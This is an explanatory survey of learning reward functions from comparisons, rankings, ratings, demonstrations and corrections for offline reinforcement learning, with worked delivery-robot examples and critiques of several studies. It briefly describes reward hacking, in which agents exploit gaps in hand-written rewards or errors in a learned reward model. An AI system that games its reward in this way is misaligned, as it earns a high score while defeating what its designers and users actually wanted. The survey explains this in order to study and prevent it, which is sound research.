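# Learning rewards from several kinds of human feedback in offline reinforcement learning

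## Rewards, recorded behaviour and the steps from feedback to policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, to collect as much reward as possible. A reward is a number that scores one step of behaviour, and a programmer usually writes the rule that produces it. Reward learning instead fits that rule to human feedback, using a statistical model to find the reward that best explains people's responses. People may compare two recordings of the agent, rate one, demonstrate the task, correct a mistake, stop the agent or describe what matters. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from recordings of past behaviour and may not try anything out while it learns. A system that combines reward learning with offline reinforcement learning could learn a new task from an old dataset and a modest number of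 human judgments, without trial and error on real roads or patients.

### States, rewards and returns

At each time step the agent finds itself in a state $s$ (its position, its speed, what its sensors show) and takes an action $a$, after which the environment moves to a new state. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. It is the thing that training produces. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one run, and a segment is a short stretch cut from a trajectory. The return of either is the sum of its rewards:

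$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) formalises the aim of reinforcement learning as finding the policy with the highest expected return.

Take a delivery robot in an office building, with three recorded routes of three steps each. Its true reward is 1 for a step that brings the parcel closer to its address and 0 for any other step. Route A gains ground every time, so its rewards are 1, 1, 1 and its return is 3. Route B spends its middle step waiting for a lift: 1, 0, 1, for a return of 2. Route C circles the lobby and earns 0. (With $\gamma = 0.9$, route A would be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The plain sums are easier to work with.)

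That reward took one sentence to write, but rewards for realistic tasks take much more work. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hand-made reward for a simulated walking robot that combines staying upright, moving forward and not wasting effort, and someone has to choose the weights. The driving reward in *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), reached after several rounds of adjustment, has eight terms. They include +20 for reaching the goal, −40 for a collision, −6 for leaving the road, +0.3 per step in the right lane, −1 for changing lane and −0.3 per step for time. Nothing about good driving implies that the collision penalty should be exactly twice the reward for arriving. With these numbers, a car that sits still in the right lane also nets zero on every step, which the time penalty was probably meant to prevent. Agents find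 such gaps and earn a high return in a way the designer never wanted, which is usually called reward hacking.

For other tasks, nobody knows how to begin writing a reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg, where the reward must be a function of the robot's sensor readings. People can recognise a well-scrambled egg on video even if they can't write that function or steer the robot arm themselves. They could in principle score every step as the robot trains, but deep reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone will watch. Researchers therefore first fit a reward model to a limited amount of feedback. This model is a function, usually a neural network, that then supplies a reward for any state and action.

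### From a comparison to a reward

The commonest feedback is a comparison, in which someone watches two segments and picks the better one. People do not always pick the segment with the higher return, so the fitting needs a rule for how often they will. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength $w$ and sets the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ to $w_i/(w_i + w_j)$. Returns can be negative and strengths cannot, so reward learning takes the exponential of the return as the strength, $w = e^{\beta R}$. For routes A and B this gives

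$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

where dividing top and bottom by $e^{\beta R(A)}$ yields the right-hand form. That form is the logistic function of the difference in returns, and nothing else about the two segments enters it. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess ratings, where the gap in Elo points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

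The rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets how closely the choices follow the returns. With $\beta = 1$, a person prefers A to B with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.73$, B to C with 0.88, and A to C with 0.95. With $\beta = 3$, the probability of preferring A to B rises to 0.95. At $\beta = 0$, both options are equally likely, and in the limit of infinite $\beta$, the person always picks the higher return. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) assumes this limit in its baseline runs.

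The number 0.95 came up twice there because only the product of $\beta$ and the difference in returns matters. A careful judge of a small difference can therefore produce the same choice probabilities as a careless judge of a large one. Many implementations drop $\beta$ from the formula and let the scale of the learned reward absorb it. For the same reason, values of $\beta$ from different papers are not directly comparable. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) simulates comparisons with $\beta = 5$, which suggests a very reliable judge, but applies it to the average reward per step. On the three-step routes, that would give a probability of 0.84 for choosing A over B.

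Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the observed choices become likely. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss, a sum over all labelled pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \Big[\, y \log \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + (1-y)\log \hat P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \Big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the person preferred the first segment, 0 if the second and 0.5 for a tie, and $\hat P$ is the Bradley–Terry probability computed from the model's predicted returns. If an untrained model gives every step a reward of 0, it predicts 0.5 for every pair, and a label preferring A to B gives a loss of $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$. If A's predicted return is 1 higher than B's, the same label gives a loss of 0.31, while the opposite label gives 1.31. If A's predicted return is 3 higher than C's, a label preferring C to A gives a loss of 3.05. Labels with a lower predicted probability produce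 larger losses, and training reduces the total loss by widening or narrowing the gap between the two segments' predicted returns.

The model can learn the size of the reward gap between A and B only if the labels sometimes disagree. With a single label preferring A, widening the gap always lowers the loss, so the best gap is infinite. If 100 people compare the two routes and 73 pick A, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.73, which corresponds to a gap of very nearly 1, the true value. The model therefore learns how much better A is from the noise in human choices. In practice most pairs get only one label, so the network has to rely on labels for similar segments, and some safeguard has to keep the gaps from growing without limit. Christiano and colleagues hold back some of the labels to check for overfitting. They also assume that one answer in ten is random, so the predicted probability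 never exceeds 0.95, however obvious the choice.

No number of such comparisons can determine the absolute level of the rewards. Learned returns of 1, 0 and −2 for the three routes fit the labels as well as 3, 2 and 0 because the differences are the same. Adding a constant to every step's reward likewise leaves the fit unchanged when the segments have equal length. A single comparison also can't show which step of route B was the weak one. The rewards 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1 have the same sum, so only further comparisons that combine the same steps with different ones can distinguish them.

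### Learning a policy from recordings

In online reinforcement learning, the agent acts, observes the result, improves its policy and acts again. Off-policy methods also reuse older experience but keep adding to it. Offline reinforcement learning uses an existing dataset, often collected with an unknown policy, and the agent interacts with the environment only after training ends. Levine and colleagues motivate this approach by noting that in robotics, health care and driving, collecting new experience is expensive or dangerous, while logs of past behaviour may be plentiful.

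Offline agents have difficulty with actions that the logs do not contain. Most of the relevant algorithms learn a Q-function, which estimates the return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then continues from there. The policy favours the action with the highest estimate. If none of the three routes uses the stairs, the Q-function's estimate for "take the stairs" is essentially a guess, and if it is too high, the policy will choose the stairs. An online agent would try them, fall and revise the estimate, but an offline agent cannot correct it this way. The error also spreads to the estimates for earlier states, because the estimate for each state depends on those for the states that follow.

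Coverage is how much of what a good policy needs appears in the data. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define one part of coverage, called support. An action has support in a state if its share of the recorded actions there exceeds a small threshold. Data can have good coverage even if no single recording shows the whole task. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained an agent to circle a maze counter-clockwise from data that contained only trips between random points. This was possible because the trips together included every part of the circle.

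The dominant answer to poor coverage is pessimism, which means penalising or avoiding actions that the dataset does not support. It has a price, since a good action that nobody recorded stays out of reach, but it keeps the policy away from guesses. Three algorithms recur in the experiments on learned rewards:

- IQL (implicit Q-learning), the method of *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), evaluates only actions that occur in the dataset and uses a lopsided form of regression to estimate the value of the better ones among them.
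- CQL (conservative Q-learning) belongs to the methods that, in the description of *Efficient Robotic Manipulation Through Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning and Goal-Aware State Information* (2021), change the training objective so that the Q-function errs on the low side.
- TD3BC takes an existing algorithm called TD3 and, as *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes, adds a term to its policy update that rewards imitation of the recorded actions.

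### The pipeline

With a reward model on one side and an offline algorithm on the other, the full procedure has six steps.

1. Choose segments from the dataset, in pairs if the feedback is a comparison. Random choice is the simplest method.
2. Collect labels. These are human labels if people watch the segments and respond, and scripted labels if a program computes the response from the true reward, for example by always preferring the segment with the higher return.
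3. Fit the reward model to the labels. For tasks with numerical inputs, Yuan and colleagues use three copies of a small three-layer network and squash their outputs, so that no single step can earn an extreme reward.
4. Relabel the dataset: run the reward model over every recorded step and write its output in as the reward. A few labels go a long way here. In one maze task, 15 comparisons gave Shin and colleagues a reward for a million recorded steps.
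5. Train a policy on the relabelled dataset with IQL, CQL, TD3BC or another offline algorithm. The algorithm treats the learned rewards as it would any others, so researchers can swap it without touching the reward model.
6. Score the policy by letting it act in the test environment and adding up the true reward, which the learner has not seen until now.

Studies usually report a normalized score, which rescales the policy's true return so that a random policy gets 0 and a reference policy gets 100:

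$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{R_{\text{policy}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{reference}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

If random driving earns the delivery robot 0.5 and the reference policy earns 3, a policy that earns 2 scores 60. The reference differs between studies. Yuan and colleagues use an expert, Baur and colleagues use a near-optimal policy trained on the true reward, and Shin and colleagues use a policy trained offline on the same data with the true rewards. A mediocre policy can score 100 against Shin and colleagues' reference if the dataset allows nothing better.

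Outside a test environment, there is no true reward to score a policy with, which is why one has to be learned. When Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips, they could only show videos of the result. Even where a true reward exists, the final score reflects all six steps together. A low score may come from careless labels, a poorly fitted reward, recordings that cover too little, or an unstable algorithm, while good recordings may contribute more to a high score than a good reward does. Separating these causes requires experiments beyond the pipeline.

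### Three senses of "offline"

"Offline" refers to three arrangements in this literature, and a study can adopt one without the others. The feedback may be fixed in advance, with all labels collected before policy training starts and none given on the new policy's behaviour. The segments people judge may come from stored data, so nobody has to run the robot to produce them. The policy may also train without interacting with the environment, which is offline reinforcement learning in the strict sense.

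| Study | Feedback | Segments | Policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Arrives throughout training | Fresh runs of the current policy | By interaction |
| Yuan and colleagues, benchmark | Fixed in advance | Stored datasets | Without interaction |
| Shin and colleagues | Complete before policy training | Stored datasets | Without interaction |
| Metz and colleagues | Fixed in advance | Simulator runs made for the study | By interaction |
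| Baur and colleagues | Fixed in advance | Simulator runs made for the study | By interaction |

Uni-RLHF, the platform behind the benchmark of Yuan and colleagues, also has an online mode, in which annotators label an agent's behaviour as it trains. OPRL, the method of Shin and colleagues, collects labels in rounds and uses the current reward model to choose the next pair, so the pairs are not fixed in advance. It still collects all its labels before policy training begins, and none of them concerns the new policy's behaviour.

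The difference between the last two columns of the table affects how to interpret a score. Metz and colleagues and Baur and colleagues train policies with PPO (in the case of MAVRL, on the control tasks), an algorithm that keeps acting in the environment. Such a policy can reach states where the reward model had no feedback and exploit reward errors there. Christiano and colleagues saw this happen when labels stopped keeping pace with the policy, so they kept collecting them. A pessimistic offline policy stays close to the recorded behaviour, so it would never expose many of these errors. Results from the two PPO studies are therefore good evidence about what a reward model learns from different kinds of feedback, but much weaker evidence about how that model would perform in offline training.

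## Comparisons, rankings and ratings

People can judge recorded behaviour by saying which of two segments is better, ranking several segments, or rating a single one. A program can convert rankings and ratings into comparisons, but the three types of feedback carry different information, and each needs its own rule linking the person's answer to the return.

### Ties and degrees of preference

The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie, so the loss counts a tie as half a vote for each side, which Yuan and colleagues write as (0.5, 0.5). The loss is then lowest when the two predicted returns are equal. If the model predicts a return for route A that is 1 higher than for route B, the loss on a tie label is 0.81, compared with 0.69 when the returns are equal. A tie also doesn't record how good the two clips are. White, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*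 that someone who finds both clips bad has no way to say so. A tie is also different from "can't tell", which some studies offer as a separate answer and leave out of the training data.

A graded label such as (0.75, 0.25) records how much better one segment is than the other. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.75, which corresponds to a gap in returns of ln 3, or 1.10. One graded label therefore determines the size of the gap, which one plain label can't do. The 0.75 is a measured proportion if three people out of four picked route A. But if one person clicked "slightly better", the researcher chose the number, and choosing 0.9 instead would have doubled the gap to 2.20.

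Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, cite work from 2021 in which graded comparisons outperformed plain ones. Language-model developers often collect the grades and then discard them. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes a five-point scale running from "A much better" to "B much better" and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. The developers of the early project that used the eight-point scale reduced each rating to a winner and a loser before training the reward model.

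### Do people compare returns or decisions?

The Bradley–Terry rule, as reward learning uses it, assumes that people compare returns. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how well the agent acted given where it was. Their measure is regret. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return available from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the highest available once the agent has taken action $a$ there. Then

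$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[\, V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \,\big]$$

Each term is the return lost by taking the action, so a segment without mistakes has a regret of 0. The choice probability is the same logistic function as before, but it uses the difference in regret instead of the difference in returns, and the segment with lower regret is more likely to be chosen.

Suppose the delivery robot's reward is now −1 per step until the parcel arrives. Two segments of two steps both start five steps from the address. In one the robot walks towards it, and in the other it walks away. Both returns are −2, so the return model gives each segment a 0.5 probability of being preferred. The robot that walked away is now seven steps from the address instead of three, so its segment has a regret of 4, and the regret model gives the other segment a 0.98 probability of being preferred. Knox and colleagues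 also give a case in which the two models rank the segments in opposite orders. One car is speeding towards a brick wall and is bound to hit it, but the clip ends before the crash. Another car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher return, because the scrape lowers the second car's return and the first car's crash isn't in the clip.

Cutting behaviour into clips makes the two models disagree. They give identical probabilities when two runs start in the same state, continue until the task ends and involve no randomness.

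Knox and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for regret. They prove that unlimited comparisons made by regret determine a reward with the same best policies as the true one, while comparisons made by return may not. A constant added to every step's reward cancels out when segments are equally long, so comparing their returns can't distinguish the robot's −1 per step from +1, under which the best policy would avoid the address for as long as possible. Comparing returns can also fail when outcomes are random, as when one action always gives 0 and another gives $r$ or −10 with equal odds. Someone who compares returns without error prefers $r$ to 0 and 0 to −10, whether $r$ is 9 or 11. The gamble is worth taking only when $r$ is 11, so these labels can't show whether to take it. Someone judging by regret would approve or reject the gamble itself, whatever its outcome.

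To see which model fits people's choices better, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 online workers who had first learned the rewards of a grid-based delivery game. The regret model fit better, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for the return model, but guessing gives 0.69, so both models leave most of the uncertainty unexplained. The regret model also led to a near-optimal policy more often when training sets were small, though both models always did so when training sets were large. The regret model assumes that people can recognise a good move, which is easier after playing the game themselves than when watching an unfamiliar robot.

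Fitting the wrong model changes the meaning of the result. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret and the researcher fits returns. The learned number for each step then approximates the optimal advantage, $Q^* - V^*$, which is 0 for the best action and negative for every other. (Contrastive preference learning puts this to use and trains a policy without a reward model.)

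How researchers ask also affects what people compare. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people each segment's return or regret beside the clip, which moved their choices towards whichever quantity they saw. Teaching people to calculate the quantity had the same effect. When people then moved to a new game, training in return carried over but training in regret did not, possibly because the regret training had tired them out. People trained to judge by return made choices that fitted the return model well, but the rewards learned from those choices did comparatively poorly.

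### Rankings

A ranking puts three or more segments in order. It records who beat whom across the whole set, and it discards the sizes of the gaps and the overall level. The usual likelihood is the Plackett–Luce model, which builds the order from the top. At each position, a segment's chance of coming next is its share of the total strength still in the pool. For the three original routes, with returns of 3, 2 and 0 and $\beta = 1$,

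$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^3}{e^3 + e^2 + e^0} \times \frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^0} = 0.71 \times 0.88 = 0.62$$

The next most likely order is B, A, C, with probability 0.25. With only two segments, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Three separate comparisons of the same routes would give slightly different evidence, because about 6% of the time the answers would form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which can't happen in a ranking.

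Sorting a hundred segments at once is impractical for a person, so LiRE, the method in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024), builds long rankings from ordinary pairwise comparisons. The annotator compares each new segment with one in the middle of the current list, then with one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until it has a place. If two segments tie, they go in the same group. If the annotator prefers B to C and then A to B, the two answers give three preference pairs, because A should also be preferred to C.

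In Choi and colleagues' robot-arm experiments with LiRE, each answer produced 11.3 training pairs on average but added only 0.47 new segments. At that rate, 500 answers give roughly 5,700 pairs over some 240 segments, whereas 500 independent pairs would cover 1,000 segments. The additional pairs are inferred by assuming that preferences are transitive, so they contain no further human judgement. They help by linking segments. A model that has to place A over B and B over C must make the gap between A and C larger than either of the other two gaps, while a segment that appears in only one independent pair has no such constraint. The links also spread mistakes, because one wrong answer can misplace a segment relative to many others. Even so, when they corrupted up to 30% of the labels, LiRE's success rates fell less than those obtained with independent pairs.

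LiRE makes a second change. The strength in the choice formula becomes the return itself, kept positive, instead of its exponential. Route A would then beat route B with probability 3/5 instead of 0.73. This stretches the differences between learned rewards at the high end. Choi and colleagues tested the two changes separately on simulated robot tasks, with 500 scripted comparisons and policies trained by IQL. The success rates, in per cent, were:

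| Training data | Strength | Box-close | Dial-turn | Lever-pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | $e^R$ | 10 | 50 | 51 |
| Ranked lists | $e^R$ | 23 | 66 | 58 |
| Independent pairs | $R$ | 11 | 77 | 70 |
| Ranked lists | $R$ | 52 | 79 | 96 |

Lists help in every column. On dial-turn, however, the gain between the top and bottom rows comes almost entirely from the new strength function. Results also vary a good deal between runs, with standard deviations of up to 18 points. Training on the Plackett–Luce likelihood of whole lists mostly did worse than splitting the lists into pairs.

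In the one test with human labels, one of the researchers gave 200 answers per method on a button-pressing task. With the new strength function, the success rate was 91% for lists and 43% for independent pairs. The difference is large, but it comes from a single annotator who knew the method. In LiRE, each question depends on the previous answer, so several people can't work on one list at the same time.

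### Three ways to read a rating

A rating is a mark for one segment, such as "bad", "ok" or "good". Ratings can show that every segment so far has been poor, which comparisons cannot, but they discard differences between segments with the same mark.

The simplest method is regression, which treats each rating as a measurement of the return and minimises the squared error $(\hat R(\sigma) - y)^2$. Suppose routes C, B and A have true returns of 0, 2 and 3 but receive ratings of 1, 2 and 3. Regression then learns returns of 1, 2 and 3, which halves the gap between C and B because the ratings happen to be evenly spaced.

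Baur and colleagues avoid this with an ordered logit model. The rater perceives the return with some noise and reports which band it falls into, and the borders between the bands are numbers called cutpoints, $\psi$. With $F$ as the logistic function, the probability of rating $k$ is

$$P(y = k) = F(\psi_k - R) - F(\psi_{k-1} - R)$$

where the lowest border is minus infinity and the highest plus infinity. Cutpoints of 1 and 3 give:

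| Route | Return | Bad | Ok | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| B | 2 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| C | 0 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The bands can have any width, so "ok" can cover a wide range of returns for one person and a narrow range for another. Adding 1 to every return and to both cutpoints leaves the table unchanged. Ratings therefore determine the level of the rewards only relative to the rater's cutpoints. If the cutpoints are unknown, ratings don't determine the absolute level any more than comparisons do.

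White and colleagues use a third treatment. They rescale the predicted returns so that the worst rated segment has $\tilde R = 0$ and the best has $\tilde R = 1$, and they place the borders $\bar R_i$ so that each band holds as many segments as the human put in that class. The probability of class $i$ is then

$$Q(i) = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R - \bar R_i)(\tilde R - \bar R_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(\tilde R - \bar R_j)(\tilde R - \bar R_{j+1})}}$$

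where $k$ sets how closely the ratings follow the returns. Inside a band, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so the minus sign makes the exponent positive and that class the most likely. The three routes, one per class, rescale to 0, 0.67 and 1, with inner borders at 0.33 and 0.83. With $k = 30$, route B is "ok" with probability 0.97.

The appendix to Yuan and colleagues' paper gives this formula without the minus sign or $k$. With that version, Route B would be "bad" with probability 0.38 and "ok", the correct class, with probability 0.29, the lowest of the three. This is presumably a misprint, but anyone implementing the method should use the original formula.

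White and colleagues' loss depends on the distance between rating classes. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) objects that cross-entropy ignores the order of the classes, and so penalizes mistaking a 3 for a 4 as much as mistaking it for a 1. That is true of an ordinary classifier, but White and colleagues' classes are bands that lie in order along the scale of returns. For a segment in the lowest band, the next band therefore has a higher probability than the top one.

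The objection from Kharyal and colleagues is stronger. They argue that the loss pulls all segments of a class towards the middle of its band, so even the true reward may not minimise the loss. The algebra doesn't support this for the outer classes, although White and colleagues also describe a peak in the middle of every band. The squared term $\tilde R^2$ cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction, so the probability of the best class keeps rising until $\tilde R = 1$. The loss therefore pushes the best segments together at the top of the scale and the worst at the bottom. The objection still holds, because the loss erases real differences within a class in either case.

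### Learning from the order of ratings

Kharyal and colleagues' method, R4, uses ratings only to order segments. At each training step, it picks one segment from each rating class, predicts their returns and ranks them by those predictions. The loss is the mean squared difference between these ranks and the human ratings. R4 uses a smoothed version of the ranks because ordinary ranks change in jumps, which gradient methods can't optimize.

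If the classes are numbered from 0, routes C, B and A have ratings of 0, 1 and 2. If the model predicts the highest return for B, then A, then C, the ranks of A and B are each off by one and the loss is 2/3. The loss is 0 when the order is correct, whether the predicted returns for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0 or 100, 1 and 0. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, with noise-free ratings, the loss is lowest for exactly those rewards that put the classes in the right order. The true reward is therefore always among the solutions, but R4 can't distinguish it from the others because the loss doesn't determine the sizes of the rewards. Those sizes matter when a policy must choose between a small gain now and a larger one later.

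The policy results are good, with qualifications. In the first experiment, a program rated stored trajectories on three simulated control tasks. The feedback was offline, but the policies were trained with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that acts in the environment. R4 had a higher average final return than White and colleagues' method on all three tasks, for example 3,638 against 1,746 on Half Cheetah. With five runs each, the difference in final return was statistically significant only on Reacher, a robot-arm task ($p = 0.04$, although the text gives $p < 0.03$ throughout). On the other two tasks, R4 learned significantly faster.

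A second experiment used scripted feedback, gathered during training on six tasks, and added PEBBLE, SURF and QPA, which learn from comparisons. R4 ended with significantly higher returns than every other method on four tasks. Every method received the same number of labels, which favours comparisons in one respect, since each covers two clips. But the scripted ratings were very fine-grained. On one walking task the program sorted the first 40 clips into sixteen classes and later ones into ten, without error. One such rating can convey far more information than a comparison, which provides one bit, and a human rater would struggle to be that precise.

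The same experiment shows that a higher policy score does not always mean the learned reward agrees better with the true one. Kharyal and colleagues measured how similarly the learned and true rewards rank the trajectories from training, on a scale from −1 to 1. On the cheetah-running task, PEBBLE's reward reached 0.88 and R4's reached 0.60, but R4's policy scored 748 and PEBBLE's scored 464.

In a test with human labels, eight people rated clips from one or both of two tasks, and the researchers trained rewards on 100 ratings per person per task. R4 again beat White and colleagues' method, with average returns of 1,410 against 724 on a hopping task. Nobody in this study made comparisons, so it can't show whether ratings are better to collect than comparisons.

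### Is comparing easier than rating?

Researchers commonly say that people find comparisons easier or give them more reliably. Yuan and colleagues write that crowdsourcing tends to favour relative judgements, but that ratings can be less demanding. Lambert gives the usual intuition that telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than writing a good one. This is a reason to ask people for judgements rather than demonstrations, but it supports ratings as much as comparisons.

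White and colleagues had twenty people spend 30 minutes rating clips of one or two seconds as good or bad, and another 30 minutes comparing pairs of them, in random order. Participants gave 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. They described comparing as more demanding and more discouraging, though they liked the two tasks about equally. Policies learned from ratings performed similarly to, or somewhat better than, those learned from comparisons.

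Those speeds count answers, and each comparison covers two clips, so people who compared got through about 17 clips a minute and people who rated got through 14. Since a good-or-bad rating and a comparison each carry at most one bit, ratings still delivered more information per minute. This may not hold for scales with more classes. When one of the researchers rated with two to eight classes, three to seven worked better than two or eight, and the paper attributes the drop at eight to the difficulty of giving so many classes a consistent meaning.

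Faster feedback is not necessarily more reliable. Testing reliability would require people to judge the same clips twice, and neither White and colleagues nor Kharyal and colleagues report such a test. In the R4 study, people often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign of preferences that the true reward misses, but inconsistent rating could equally explain it. The participants also chose from 4 to 12 classes, so a rating of 3 meant different things from different people. Comparisons have a clear advantage here because a researcher can pool them from many people without first working out each person's scale.

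Language-model developers mostly train on comparisons and use ratings as supplementary data, according to Lambert. Some derive the comparisons from ratings. In the UltraFeedback dataset, for example, the highest-rated answer is paired with a random lower-rated one, so a 5 against a 4 gets the same label as a 5 against a 1. A fairer test of the two formats needs ratings and preferences for the same answers, which NVIDIA provided in 2024 by adding preferences to already rated answers in HelpSteer2-Preference. Because the answers are the same, such data can show which format trains the better reward model, but it can't show which is easier to give unless time and effort are also recorded. The 2025 successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, contains preferences across many tasks and languages. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and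 the methods used to collect it, so the industry's reliance on comparisons is weak evidence that they work better.

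## Demonstrations, corrections, stops and descriptions

Besides watching clips and comparing or rating them, people can perform the task themselves, interrupt the agent, or point out which features of its behaviour matter. Learning a reward from such input requires a guess about what else the person could have done. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a general method, which is to list the options the person had, translate each one into robot behaviour, and assume that the chance of choosing an option grows exponentially with its return. In a comparison, the options are the two clips on the screen. Someone who presses an off switch could have left it alone, and someone who demonstrates a task could have performed any other run. The researcher can't observe the options in these last two cases, and a wrong guess about them can produce a wrong reward.

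### Demonstrations

A demonstration is a run in which a person performs the task as well as they can. Researchers call learning a reward from demonstrations inverse reinforcement learning. (Behavioural cloning is a different method, which trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions and learns no reward.)

Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice among whole trajectories. If the delivery robot's three routes, with returns of 3, 2 and 0, were the only ones possible, a person would demonstrate route A with probability 0.71, which is also the chance of ranking it first. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that nobody can choose a whole trajectory in advance if it depends on chance, such as whether the lift comes. They model a series of choices between actions instead, each made in the state the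 person has actually reached. Baur and colleagues do the same:

$$P(\xi \mid r) = \prod_{(s,a) \in \xi} \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*(s,b)}}$$

Here $\xi$ is the demonstration and the sum is over every action available in the state. Suppose the robot from earlier, which gets a reward of −1 per step, is five steps from the address. Walking towards it has an action value of −5, standing still −6 and walking away −7. With $\beta = 1$, the demonstrator chooses these actions with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Ghosal and colleagues use a softened action value, which allows for noise in the demonstrator's later choices too, whereas $Q^*$ is calculated for perfect behaviour from the next step on.

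All three actions earn −1 now, so the immediate reward can't explain why the demonstrator prefers one of them. The explanation lies in what happens afterwards, which is why the formula needs action values. But those values depend on the reward, which is still unknown, and the direct solution would be to solve a full reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward. Baur and colleagues avoid this by training a second network for the action values alongside the reward model. An extra term in the loss ties the two together by pulling the reward of each recorded step towards

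$$Q(s,a) - \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and the next recorded action. With $\gamma = 1$, a robot that walks steadily towards the address gets −5 − (−4) = −1, the correct reward. The difference is only correct if the next action is the best one available, however. If the robot turns round on its second step, that step has a value of −6, and the first step gets a reward of +1. A skilled demonstrator rarely makes such mistakes, but the recordings that people compare, rate or stop are full of them.

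Demonstrations contain little information about states the expert never visits. Baur and colleagues found that demonstrations in a grid world left little uncertainty about the reward along the expert's path but left the reward undetermined in large regions elsewhere. Unvisited states affect the formula only through the values of the actions the expert rejected. Suppose the robot could also cut through a kitchen. An expert choosing between the two routes takes the corridor with probability 0.993 if the kitchen route has a value of −10, and with probability practically 1 if it has a value of −100. Demonstrations therefore give little evidence about whether a rejected route is slow or disastrous, and a policy that ends up in the kitchen has no useful reward to guide it out.

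The learned reward also depends on how reliable the demonstrator is assumed to be. For a perfectly rational person, the model of Jeon and colleagues requires only that no other trajectory have a higher return than the demonstrated one. A reward of zero everywhere meets this requirement, so a method that checks nothing else can learn a trivial reward. With a finite $\beta$, the zero reward fits worse, because it gives each of the robot's three actions a probability of 1/3, while a better reward gives the demonstrated action 0.67.

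Metz and colleagues use a simpler method that needs no action values. They pair each demonstration with a segment of random behaviour, label the demonstration as preferred and train the reward model on the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. This replaces all the runs the expert could have chosen with a single bad one. In their experiments, random segments worked better for this than other imperfect behaviour did. However, a reward model can fit these pairs without learning the whole task. A walking robot that moves its joints at random soon falls over, so a reward for staying upright would account for most of the labels even if it ignored how far the robot walked.

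Their demonstrations also differ from those a person would normally give. An expert policy takes over from a state that a weaker policy reached and continues for up to 50 steps, so many of these segments show recoveries from awkward positions. Someone performing the task from the beginning would seldom need to make such recoveries. Ordinary human demonstrations would probably leave more of the reward undetermined.

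### Corrections

A correction is an improved version of a particular segment. Metz and colleagues use the same expert segments as corrections, but pair each with the weaker segment it replaces. The loss is again the one used for comparisons. Both segments start in the same state, so neither can be better because of a lucky starting position. The simulation keeps a correction only if it has a higher return than the original, but that return can still be low. If the robot was already falling over when the segment began, even the best correction may earn very little.

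Jeon and colleagues call this an improvement and reserve the word correction for a physical push. A push changes a moving robot's position at one moment. The model keeps the start and end of the planned path fixed and bends the rest smoothly to pass through the new position. The options are all the pushes the person could have given.

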